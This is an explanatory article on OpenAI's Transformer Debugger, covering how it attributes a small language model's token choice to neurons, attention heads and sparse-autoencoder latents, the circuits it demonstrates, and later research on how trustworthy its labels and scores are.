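# Transformer Debugger: OpenAI's open-source tool for tracing why small language models produce their outputs

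## What is the Transformer Debugger, and what ideas does it combine?

The Transformer Debugger (TDB) is an open-source research tool for investigating why a small language model produced a particular output. OpenAI's Superalignment team released it in March 2024. The company had formed the team in July 2023 to work on aligning AI systems smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. A language model takes in a text and scores every candidate for the next word. Without writing any code, a TDB user can enter a text, name two candidates and get a ranked list of the internal parts of the model that raised one candidate's score relative to the other's. OpenAI set up the public release for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that was tiny by 2024 standards.

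TDB helps users investigate why a model outputs token A instead of token B for a given prompt, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. It can also help explain an intermediate step, such as why attention head H attends to token T. Attention heads are the units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In both cases, TDB identifies the components that contributed and shows a short machine-written explanation of what usually activates each one. It also traces connections between components so that the user can piece together a circuit, a connected set of components that carries out an identifiable computation.

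OpenAI created the public code repository on March 11, 2024, under the permissive MIT license, according to Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software. A forum post, *Transformer Debugger* (2024), announced the tool to alignment researchers the next day. The package consisted of a web application called the neuron viewer, which hosts TDB and a page on each component; a server that runs the model and supplies the data; a small library for running GPT-2 models and recording their activations; and a collection of the text samples that most strongly activate each component. The suggested citation lists Dan Mossing first. The other ten contributors are Joshua Achiam, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata, Tom Dupré la Tour, Leo Gao, Jan Leike, William Saunders, Henk Tillman, Jeff Wu and Catherine Yeh.

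Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, announced the release in a thread on X, where he wrote that OpenAI had already been using the tool internally. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024) quoted his explanation that a user can ablate individual neurons (switch them off partway through a run) and see what changes. Leike presented this as a quick way to find circuits by hand.

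The tool grew out of a team of four under Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. By Saunders's account, the first job there was training language models to spot mistakes in other models' output. Saunders then refined an idea of Cammarata's into a method for having one language model explain the internals of another. OpenAI published that method in May 2023. Saunders, already the company's interpretability team manager, told TechCrunch in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* that the aim was to anticipate what problems an AI system would have. Saunders went on to manage the four-person team that developed the tool while studying how a model's features behave in context. Saunders resigned on February 15, 2024, twenty-five days before the repository appeared.

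### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cuts the input into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and passes those vectors through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the arithmetic compactly. If $r_j^{(i)}$ is the vector at token position $j$ after layer $i$, then

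$$r_j^{(i)} = r_j^{(i-1)} + a_j^{(i)} + m_j^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block and $m$ the output of the MLP block. The running vector $r$ is the residual stream. Each block reads the current total and adds something to it, so the vector that comes out at the end is a sum of contributions from every block that came before. This is a large part of why it makes sense to ask how much a given component contributed.

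After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

So explaining why the model favors token A over token B means explaining one number, the logit difference. A difference of zero means the model rates the two tokens equally likely, and anything that raises the difference favors A.

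The MLP block works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector from the residual stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The 3,072 numbers after the nonlinear function are the activations of that layer's neurons, which gives GPT-2 small 36,864 neurons in all. A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights form a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

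Only attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has twelve of them in each layer. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and every earlier one, then adds a mix of information from those positions in those proportions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. For example, Arora and colleagues used the prompt "The athlete that the managers like", from a grammar benchmark. The next word should be "does", to agree with "athlete", although the nearest noun is plural. If the model predicts "does" because "athlete" is singular, at least one head must have moved that information to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. TDB's second kind of question is why such a head attends to a particular token.

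### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

Many neurons appear to detect several things at once, a property researchers call polysemanticity. This makes it hard to explain a model's output by working out what each neuron detects and then following the neurons that matter. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron was active on a prompt learns little about what the model was computing.

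The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts, so they rarely interfere with one another.

Bricken and colleagues also showed that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose that a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and that the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty in a quarter of cases but must split its probability among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron turns on for the first two features, the model always splits its probability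 between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Because training reduces loss, it favors the neuron that responds to two features. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to design models whose neurons each respond to one feature and instead tried to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Their instrument was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations in terms of a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is a direction in the space of activations. An encoder reads an activation vector $x$ and computes how strongly each latent is present:

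$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of the latents' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total amount of latent activity:

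$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The penalty is important because it pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from only a few latents. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. With eight times as many latents as neurons, there are endless ways to rebuild any given vector, and most of them would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. The hope is that if only a few latents are used at a time, each latent will stand for one recognizable thing, and many of the latents they examined did seem to. Increasing $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

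The rebuilt vector is always an approximation, and the leftover error has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for preferring to work with the model's own neurons.

The case against neurons has weakened considerably since TDB came out. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block instead of the neuron activations inside it, which alone made the circuits about a hundred times larger. With that fixed and a better method for ranking neurons, around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted almost fully for its behavior on the grammar benchmark, making the circuit about as compact as those built from SAE latents. Cammarata, a TDB contributor who has changed position on neurons, proposes as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the famous examples of superposition were misread,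 and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

inneratom-ai (2026) questions this view in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Cammarata estimates a different property, since thousands of neurons could be active at once and each still be readable. But the number matters to anyone hoping for a short list of causes. The newer evidence also comes mostly from models much larger and more recent than GPT-2 small. TDB's users can look at both neurons and latents, and OpenAI supplied latents for both the attention and MLP blocks.

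### Explain, simulate, score

Whichever unit one prefers, there are far too many for people to label by hand, so TDB uses automated interpretability. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Cammarata with the idea behind the method, which was to have GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, explain neurons. It credits Saunders with the scheme for scoring the explanations. Eight of the paper's ten authors later contributed to TDB.

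The procedure has three steps, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out in plain terms.

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives text excerpts on which a neuron was highly active, with the activation marked token by token, and writes a short phrase saying what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives that phrase and some text without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron would be at each token if the phrase were right.
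3. **Score.** A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The main measure is their correlation, so an explanation that allows perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores around 0.

Simulation gives each explanation a numerical score without a human judge, which makes it possible to compare explanation methods across a whole network. Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "punctuation" when it is active only on periods. The simulator will predict activity on commas too, and the score will drop. However, the score depends on GPT-4 both to write the explanation and to simulate the neuron, so a good explanation can still score badly if the simulator uses it poorly.

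Bills and colleagues ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model and published the results, although most of the explanations scored poorly. They also built a neuron viewer for browsing the explanations, and the web application that hosts TDB has the same name.

### What these methods left out

OpenAI's announcement of the same title acknowledged a limit that better scores would not remove. The method explains a neuron's behavior as a function of the input text, but not its effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might be raising the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the explanation "periods" would be equally accurate in both cases.

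Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the model toward the word "John" both on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. An SAE does not by itself supply the missing description of effects on the output, because its training objective covers only the reconstruction of activations. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left the latents' effects on the output out of training so that they could use them afterward as an independent check.

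An explanation also may not show what a component did in a particular prediction, because it summarizes the component's behavior over a large body of text. On the prompt about the athlete and the managers, a neuron labeled "plural nouns" might well be active at "managers" but have no effect on the choice between "does" and "do", while a neuron with a seemingly irrelevant label might determine that choice. Telling them apart requires measuring each component's effect on this logit difference on this prompt.

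Members of the 2023 project had already started in that direction. Wu built infrastructure for ablating neurons, and Mossing ran the final experiments on scoring explanations by the effects of ablation and built interfaces for viewing the connections between neurons. TDB combines these pieces. For a single prompt, it estimates how much each component changed the number the user asked about, and it shows that estimate next to a general explanation of what the component responds to. The user must then judge whether the two together explain the result.

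## How does it trace an output to parts of the model?

TDB consists of two programs. The neuron viewer is a React app that runs in the user's browser. The activation server runs the user's text through GPT-2 small and returns the numbers that the viewer displays.

The server uses the release's own GPT-2 library, which provides hooks. These are points in the forward pass (one run of the model from input text to scores for the next token) where extra code can copy or overwrite an activation. TDB copies activations to measure what each component did, and overwrites them to perform ablations. The server fetches datasets of top-activating text samples and existing explanations from OpenAI's public cloud storage, and it can request new explanations through OpenAI's API.

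Whoever starts the server also decides which sparse autoencoders to load with the model. According to the setup guide, *Activation Server*, loading one for the MLP blocks adds a "Use MLP autoencoder" button, which replaces MLP neurons with latents. Loading one for the attention blocks adds a "Use Attention autoencoder" button, which replaces attention heads with latents. The buttons work independently, so a user who can't interpret the neurons in a ranking can switch to MLP latents, keep the attention heads, and see whether the same prediction becomes easier to explain.

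### One session, in order

The videos OpenAI released with the tool demonstrate it on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The task makes a good demonstration because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) how GPT-2 small does it, so users can compare TDB's results with a published answer.

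The user enters the prompt, with "Mary" as the target token and "John" as the distractor. TDB runs the model and subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" at the last position. This difference is the number to explain. If there are several targets or distractors, TDB averages the logits in each group. The server can also work without a distractor, using either the target's logit alone or the target's logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

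Next, TDB ranks the model's nodes. A node is a neuron or latent at one token, or an attention head moving information from one token to another. The example prompt has 16 tokens, so GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons and 144 heads make about 610,000 nodes. Most of them have almost no effect on the choice between the two names, and the user can start with the few dozen ranked highest.

The user then reads the explanations beside those nodes and can open a component's page to compare its explanation with text that strongly activates the component.

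To test a guess, the user ablates a node. TDB overwrites the node's activation, runs the model again and recomputes the logit difference. For an attention head, TDB overwrites the attention weights, so a user can remove the head's link from "to" back to "Mary" without changing the rest of the head.

Finally, the user can pick an important node and trace upstream from it. TDB then ranks earlier nodes by their effect on that node's activation instead of on the logit difference. The user can investigate, for example, why head H attends to token T. They can repeat this step to work back toward the input and sketch a circuit.

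### Direct effect

The ranking depends on how "effect" is defined, and TDB's source code contains more than one definition. The simplest is the direct effect of one node on another, which *direct_effects.py* defines as the inner product of the first node's write vector (the vector it adds to the residual stream) with a gradient. The gradient measures how much the second node's activation would change if the residual stream just before it moved slightly in each direction.

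When the number to explain is the logit difference $L = \ell_A - \ell_B$, the relevant gradient is the one at the end of the residual stream. If $w_c$ is the write vector of component $c$ at the last token, then

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = w_c \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{final}}} \approx w_c \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output directions of the two tokens. The model computes each token's logit by taking the inner product of the final vector with that token's output direction, so a component that writes along $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ raises Mary's score relative to John's.

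The approximation leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the final vector to a standard size before the model computes the logits. The scale depends on all the components together, so a change to one slightly alters the contribution of every other. TDB's code has a setting that treats the scale as a constant. The logit difference then exactly equals the sum of the direct effects of all the neurons and heads that write to the last token, plus the contribution of the token's starting vector and some constant terms.

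This is a convenient property, but the direct effect leaves out a lot. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits a head's influence on the logits into two terms:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Here $a$ is the head's output, $W_U$ is the matrix of output directions and $R$ is everything later layers compute. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. A neuron active at the second "John" in the example has no direct effect on the prediction, because the model predicts from the last token, "to". That neuron may still be crucial if a later head carries its information forward.

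### Ablation, and a cheaper estimate of it

Ablation captures both terms. If $a_c$ is a component's activation and $a^*$ is the value that replaces it, the ablation effect is

$$\mathrm{TE}_c = L(a_c) - L(a_c \leftarrow a^*)$$

where the second term comes from running the model again with the replacement in place. Researchers often call this the total effect, since later components react to the change as they normally would.

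The result depends on the choice of $a^*$, and the obvious choice, zero, may distort it. If a neuron's activation is usually near 5, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, which may itself cause some of the damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, argue that the replacement should contain no information about the input and that nothing else in the model should change. Zero meets both conditions, as does the component's average over many texts. They propose using the constant that gives the ablated model its best average performance, so that the measured loss reflects the missing information as much as possible.

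Measuring the ablation effect of every node in the example would take about 610,000 extra forward passes. TDB therefore also computes an estimate, which *edge_attribution.py* calls attribution, or "act * grad":

$$\mathrm{Attr}_c = a_c \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

This is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the activation to zero. The gradient is the slope of the logit difference at the component's current activation, and the formula assumes that this slope stays constant between that activation and zero. For a replacement value $a^*$ other than zero, $a_c - a^*$ replaces $a_c$. Estimating the effect for every node takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients by working from the output back through the layers.

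The assumption can fail badly. Take a component C with activation $a = 1$, and suppose that

$$L(a) = 1 + 3a + \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 2.5a)$$

These numbers are invented. The 1 comes from the rest of the model, $3a$ is C's direct effect, and the last term is the output of a standby neuron that C normally keeps off. With C active, the standby neuron's input is $-0.5$, its output is zero, and $L = 4$. The slope here is 3, so attribution estimates C's effect as 3. But when the user ablates C, the standby neuron's input rises to 2 and it adds 2 to the logit difference. $L$ is then 3, so the ablation effect is 1. The attribution estimate doesn't include the standby neuron's contribution because a small change in C would not have switched that neuron on.

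Attribution can also underestimate a component's effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head chooses between two tokens, and that a component U gives the first one a lead of 4 in the head's raw attention scores. The head's attention weight on that token is $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$, and the head adds 5 times this weight to the logit difference. When the weight is near 1, it changes little with the lead. Its slope here is about 0.018, so attribution estimates U's effect as $4 \times 5 \times 0.018 \approx 0.35$. Ablating U removes the lead, so the weight drops to 0.5 and the logit difference falls by 2.41, about seven times the estimate.

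| Invented example | Direct effect on output | Attribution | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, with a standby neuron | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| U, behind a saturated head | 0 | 0.35 | 2.41 |

The second kind of error is arguably worse for someone using a ranked list. A user who ablates C will discover the discrepancy, but U may rank so low that nobody thinks to ablate it.

### Following the connections

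To assemble a circuit, the user also needs to know which components influenced which. *edge_attribution.py* extends the estimate to the connection, or edge, between an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$:

$$E_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_d} \cdot \left( \frac{\partial a_d}{\partial r} \cdot w_u \right)$$

The part in brackets is the direct effect of $u$ on $d$, where $r$ is the residual stream just before $d$. The factor in front converts this into an effect on the logit difference. If $u$ adds 2 to the activation of $d$, and each unit of that activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference, the edge scores 1. An upstream node can strongly activate a downstream one and still get an edge score near zero if the downstream node doesn't affect the choice between the two tokens.

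TDB scores the edges into an attention head's query, key and value separately. A head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token it might attend to. The match between query and key determines the attention weight, and the value is the information the head moves. Separate scores help users distinguish why a head attended to "Mary" from what it copied from that token.

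TDB's method of calculation depends on the direction of the search, according to *reconstituter_class.py*. TDB uses gradients to measure the direct writes of many upstream nodes to one downstream node in parallel. To go from one upstream node to many downstream ones, it uses Jacobian-vector products, which carry a small change forward through the network.

### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 sentences like the example. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The researchers traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

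| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", pick up the signal about "John" and make the name movers attend to that name less |
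| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little in a normal run, but copy "Mary" after an ablation of the name movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing all activity outside the circuit with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar and removed only the information about which names appeared and which one was repeated. The logit difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the original.

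The name mover heads do the last step, and two of OpenAI's four videos are about them. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through each head's value and output weights alone and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

In TDB, the name movers would probably rank near the top by direct effect, because they write in the direction of "Mary" at the last token, and the negative name movers would probably have large negative scores. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so direct effect on the output is a poor way to find them. A user should be able to find them by selecting a name mover's attention link from "to" to "Mary" and tracing upstream through that head's query.

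### When other heads take over

Suppose the user now ablates the three name movers to confirm that they matter. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the backup name movers began to copy "Mary" in their place, much as the standby neuron did in the invented example. Someone looking only at the ablation result could conclude that the name movers hardly contribute, even though they are the main heads writing the answer in the normal run.

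The direct effect measures what the name movers contributed in this run, while the ablation effect measures how much worse the model does without them. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Repair Themselves* uses the gap between the two to detect self-repair, following a definition by McGrath and colleagues (2023). One measures the direct effect of an ablation by freezing later components at their values from the normal run, and the total effect by letting them react. If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, later components have made up for part of the loss.

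One suspected cause of this compensation is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in language models trained without it. The effect also varies between transformers. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Repair Themselves* found only weak evidence of self-repair between layers in models built for tables of data.

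The user can also use TDB to look for backup heads. TDB applies ablations before it records activations, so a ranking made with the name movers ablated describes the altered run. Heads whose direct effect has risen sharply since the first ranking may be backups. The server accepts several ablations at once, so the user can ablate these heads too and check whether the logit difference collapses. Knowing where to start is harder with a behavior that nobody has studied, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 possible groups of three, and the name movers are just one of them.

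## How was it received, and how far can its answers be trusted?

TDB attracted a lot of attention from programmers but very little visible use in research. By April 10, 2025, thirteen months after the release, Ecosyste.ms counted 4,075 GitHub stars and 244 forks. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a modifiable copy of the code, so neither count measures how many people ran the tool. The announcement, *Transformer Debugger*, has a modest score of 26 on the Alignment Forum, where many of the tool's intended users read and post.

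Press coverage added little to OpenAI's own description. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, followed that description closely and called the release "a significant step towards more transparent and accountable AI", but reported no test of the tool. It also wrote about transformer models in general, although OpenAI had presented TDB as a tool for studying small language models.

Researchers mentioned TDB in lists of available tools. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) and the appendix of *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) each give it one sentence. Both describe it as a way to explain parts of a model with GPT-4 and sparse autoencoders, and neither mentions that it traces individual predictions. No published study appears to report results obtained with TDB.

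*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* suggests one reason. It looked for the circuits that larger GPT-2 models use to recall facts, which is close to what OpenAI built TDB for. But it covered dozens of kinds of knowledge, from capital cities to the past tense of verbs, using an automated search that tests which connections a model can do without. A tool for finding circuits by hand, one prompt at a time, would have been a poor fit. In GPT-2 medium, circuits with less than 10% of the original connections kept over 70% of the model's performance. The paper's stated limitations include that its circuits are coarse and that MLP blocks may need analysis at the level of neurons, which TDB does provide.

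### Two similar tools

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), an interactive debugger for language models that predates TDB, follows a prediction through the MLP blocks. At each layer it shows the model's leading candidates for the next token before and after the MLP block's update, along with the ten most active neurons. The user can switch neurons on or off. For the prompt "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top candidates were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". After Geva and colleagues switched on two neurons associated with software, the top candidates became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

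Meta released *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) in April 2024, a month after TDB came out. The tool starts from a prediction and works back through the network, keeping only the connections that contributed substantially. The user can then open an attention or MLP block to see which heads or neurons were responsible. The paper's review of existing tools covers LM-Debugger and several others but not TDB.

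| Tool | What it traces | How it describes a component | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Debugger | Updates from MLP blocks, without attention | Tokens that a neuron promotes | Any GPT-2 model; others with small code changes |
| LM Transparency Tool | Important routes through attention and MLP blocks, down to heads and neurons | Tokens that a head or neuron promotes or suppresses | GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2; tested up to 30 billion parameters |
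| TDB | Contributions to a logit difference, and connections between components | Machine-written account of what activates it | GPT-2 small in the public release |

TDB's advantages over Meta's tool are that it directly compares two candidate tokens and lets users choose between neurons and latents. Meta's tool could handle much larger models, which probably mattered more to anyone studying current systems.

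The tools also describe components differently. LM-Debugger and Meta's tool compare a component's output with the model's output directions to find the tokens it favors. This method needs no second language model, and it describes an effect on the output, which TDB's explanations omit. But it works best near the end of the network. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, which used the same technique, warns that vectors in the middle layers may not match the output directions well, so the resulting token lists can mislead. TDB's explanations can in principle describe a component in any layer, if they are accurate.

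### Demonstrations without measurements

Leike's announcement described TDB as a quick and easy way to discover circuits. The evidence OpenAI released for this is its demonstration videos on indirect object identification. The presenters already knew that the name mover heads existed, so the videos show only that TDB can display a known circuit. They don't show whether someone who didn't know the answer would find it, or how long that would take.

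OpenAI does not appear to have published a user study or a benchmark of TDB. It could have tested the tool by giving participants a behavior whose circuit only the experimenters knew, then comparing the components found by TDB users with those found by people writing their own code. Without a test of this kind, there is no basis for saying how often a TDB investigation reaches the right answer.

*Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper behind the demonstration, sets three criteria for checking a proposed circuit. A circuit is faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains all the components the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. Completeness needs its own test because a ranking from a normal run would miss most of the backup name movers. TDB's ablations help a user start these checks, but a circuit sketched from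 one prompt could fail on another.

TDB's users rely on both numbers and labels. Attribution and ablation can both mislead, but a user who doubts an attribution score can at least check it with an ablation. A doubtful label is harder to check. OpenAI's 2023 method was meant to help by scoring every explanation, but the scoring had deteriorated by the time TDB came out.

### The scorer's missing probabilities

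To score an explanation, a language model must simulate the component's activations from the explanation alone. The 2023 simulator did this for a whole text in one forward pass. Its prompt listed the text's tokens with a slot for an activation after each one, and the simulator averaged the possible values for each slot, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them. For example, if the model gave a 70% chance to 0 and a 30% chance to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the simulated activation was 3.

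This only works if the model returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of its probabilities) for tokens in the prompt. By the time of TDB's release, OpenAI's relevant production models no longer did. *Activation Server* describes the replacement, a new default simulator that asks the model to write out the tokens with a predicted activation beside each. This is much slower, because the model has to generate the answer piece by piece. The answer may also have the wrong format or fail to reproduce the original tokens. For many requests, according to the guide, the simulator logs an error and returns zero for every activation.

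These zeros can ruin a score. Suppose an explanation is perfect, but the simulator succeeds on only a fraction $p$ of the texts and returns zeros for the rest. If the program pools all the texts, and the component behaves similarly in the two groups, the correlation between simulated and real activations is

$$\rho = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p + p(1-p)(\mu/\sigma)^2}} \le \sqrt{p}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real activations. With half the requests failing, a perfect explanation scores at most 0.71 instead of 1. With three quarters failing, it scores at most 0.5. If every request fails, the correlation is undefined because the predictions never vary. A user who sees a low score would have to check the error log to know whether the explanation was bad or the simulator had failed.

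The problem leaves users of the released code without a dependable way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and results from 2023 suggest that most explanations of neurons were bad. It doesn't make the explanations themselves worse or affect TDB's rankings, which come from GPT-2 small's own activations and gradients.

### Labels for neurons and labels for latents

Cammarata reports that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, or roughly 5,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Neurons were no easier to interpret in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. By Cammarata's account, the median neuron there scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

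If the 1.7% figure held for GPT-2 small, and if TDB's top-ranked neurons were typical, about 60% of lists of thirty neurons would contain none with a good explanation. Either assumption could be wrong, because neurons in a smaller model may be easier or harder to explain, and the most influential neurons may be unusual. Still, a user in March 2024 had good reason to switch from neurons to latents.

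Researchers later found problems with latents too. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents and several simpler methods could detect concepts in text and steer a model's output toward them. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE latents for those models, so each concept had a latent nominally assigned to it.

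For detection, a language model wrote texts that expressed a concept and others that did not. The test set included hard cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For steering, Wu and colleagues altered the model's activations while it answered an instruction. A second language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat a word endlessly.

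SAEs were not competitive on either test. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods subtracted the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This method learned from labeled examples, which the SAEs did not have, and that accounts for some of the gap. But TDB's users don't have labeled examples either, so they have to rely on an automatically written label that may not match the latent.

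The detection result is more worrying for TDB than the steering result. Steering a model through a long answer is different from explaining one choice between two tokens, so a latent that steers badly might still help explain a prediction. But if a latent often fails to track the concept in its label, a user who reads the label will misunderstand what the model was doing. Labels therefore still need to be checked when TDB uses latents instead of neurons.

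In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They suspected that poor labels and poor selection had held the SAEs back. They used the tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. They looked for latents that were active on most posts with a given tag and few posts without it. After removing latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches for further testing. To steer, they fixed the chosen latent at a set strength and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

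With this procedure, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also cite Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), who found latents to be more monosemantic than neurons.

The rebuttal strengthens the case for SAEs but only partly helps TDB. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the latents that best fit their tags and tuned the steering strength separately for each, so their result covers only those selected latents. A TDB user has to interpret whichever latents influenced the prediction, including those with poor labels. Still, the result suggests that better labels could make an existing SAE more useful without retraining. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that an SAE's latents may not cover everything the model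 represents, which is a reason to keep the neuron view available.

### The return to neurons

In autumn 2026, the case for neurons became much stronger. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, far above the 1.7% figure, although the two numbers measure different things in different models. Cammarata attributes part of the change to better tools. For example, one neuron related to the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated jobs, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". The labeling tool used only the preceding text, so it missed the pattern. A bad explanation of a neuron can therefore result from a limitation of the tool that produced it.

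*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. Its five authors, all from the interpretability company Goodfire, include Cammarata, so the two studies are not independent. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

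They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.
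- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is much easier to rule out than the hard cases in AxBench. The replacement test is more informative than the 2023 score, which measured only whether simulated activations correlated with real ones. It tests whether the description preserves what matters to the rest of the model, which is closer to what a TDB user needs to know. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

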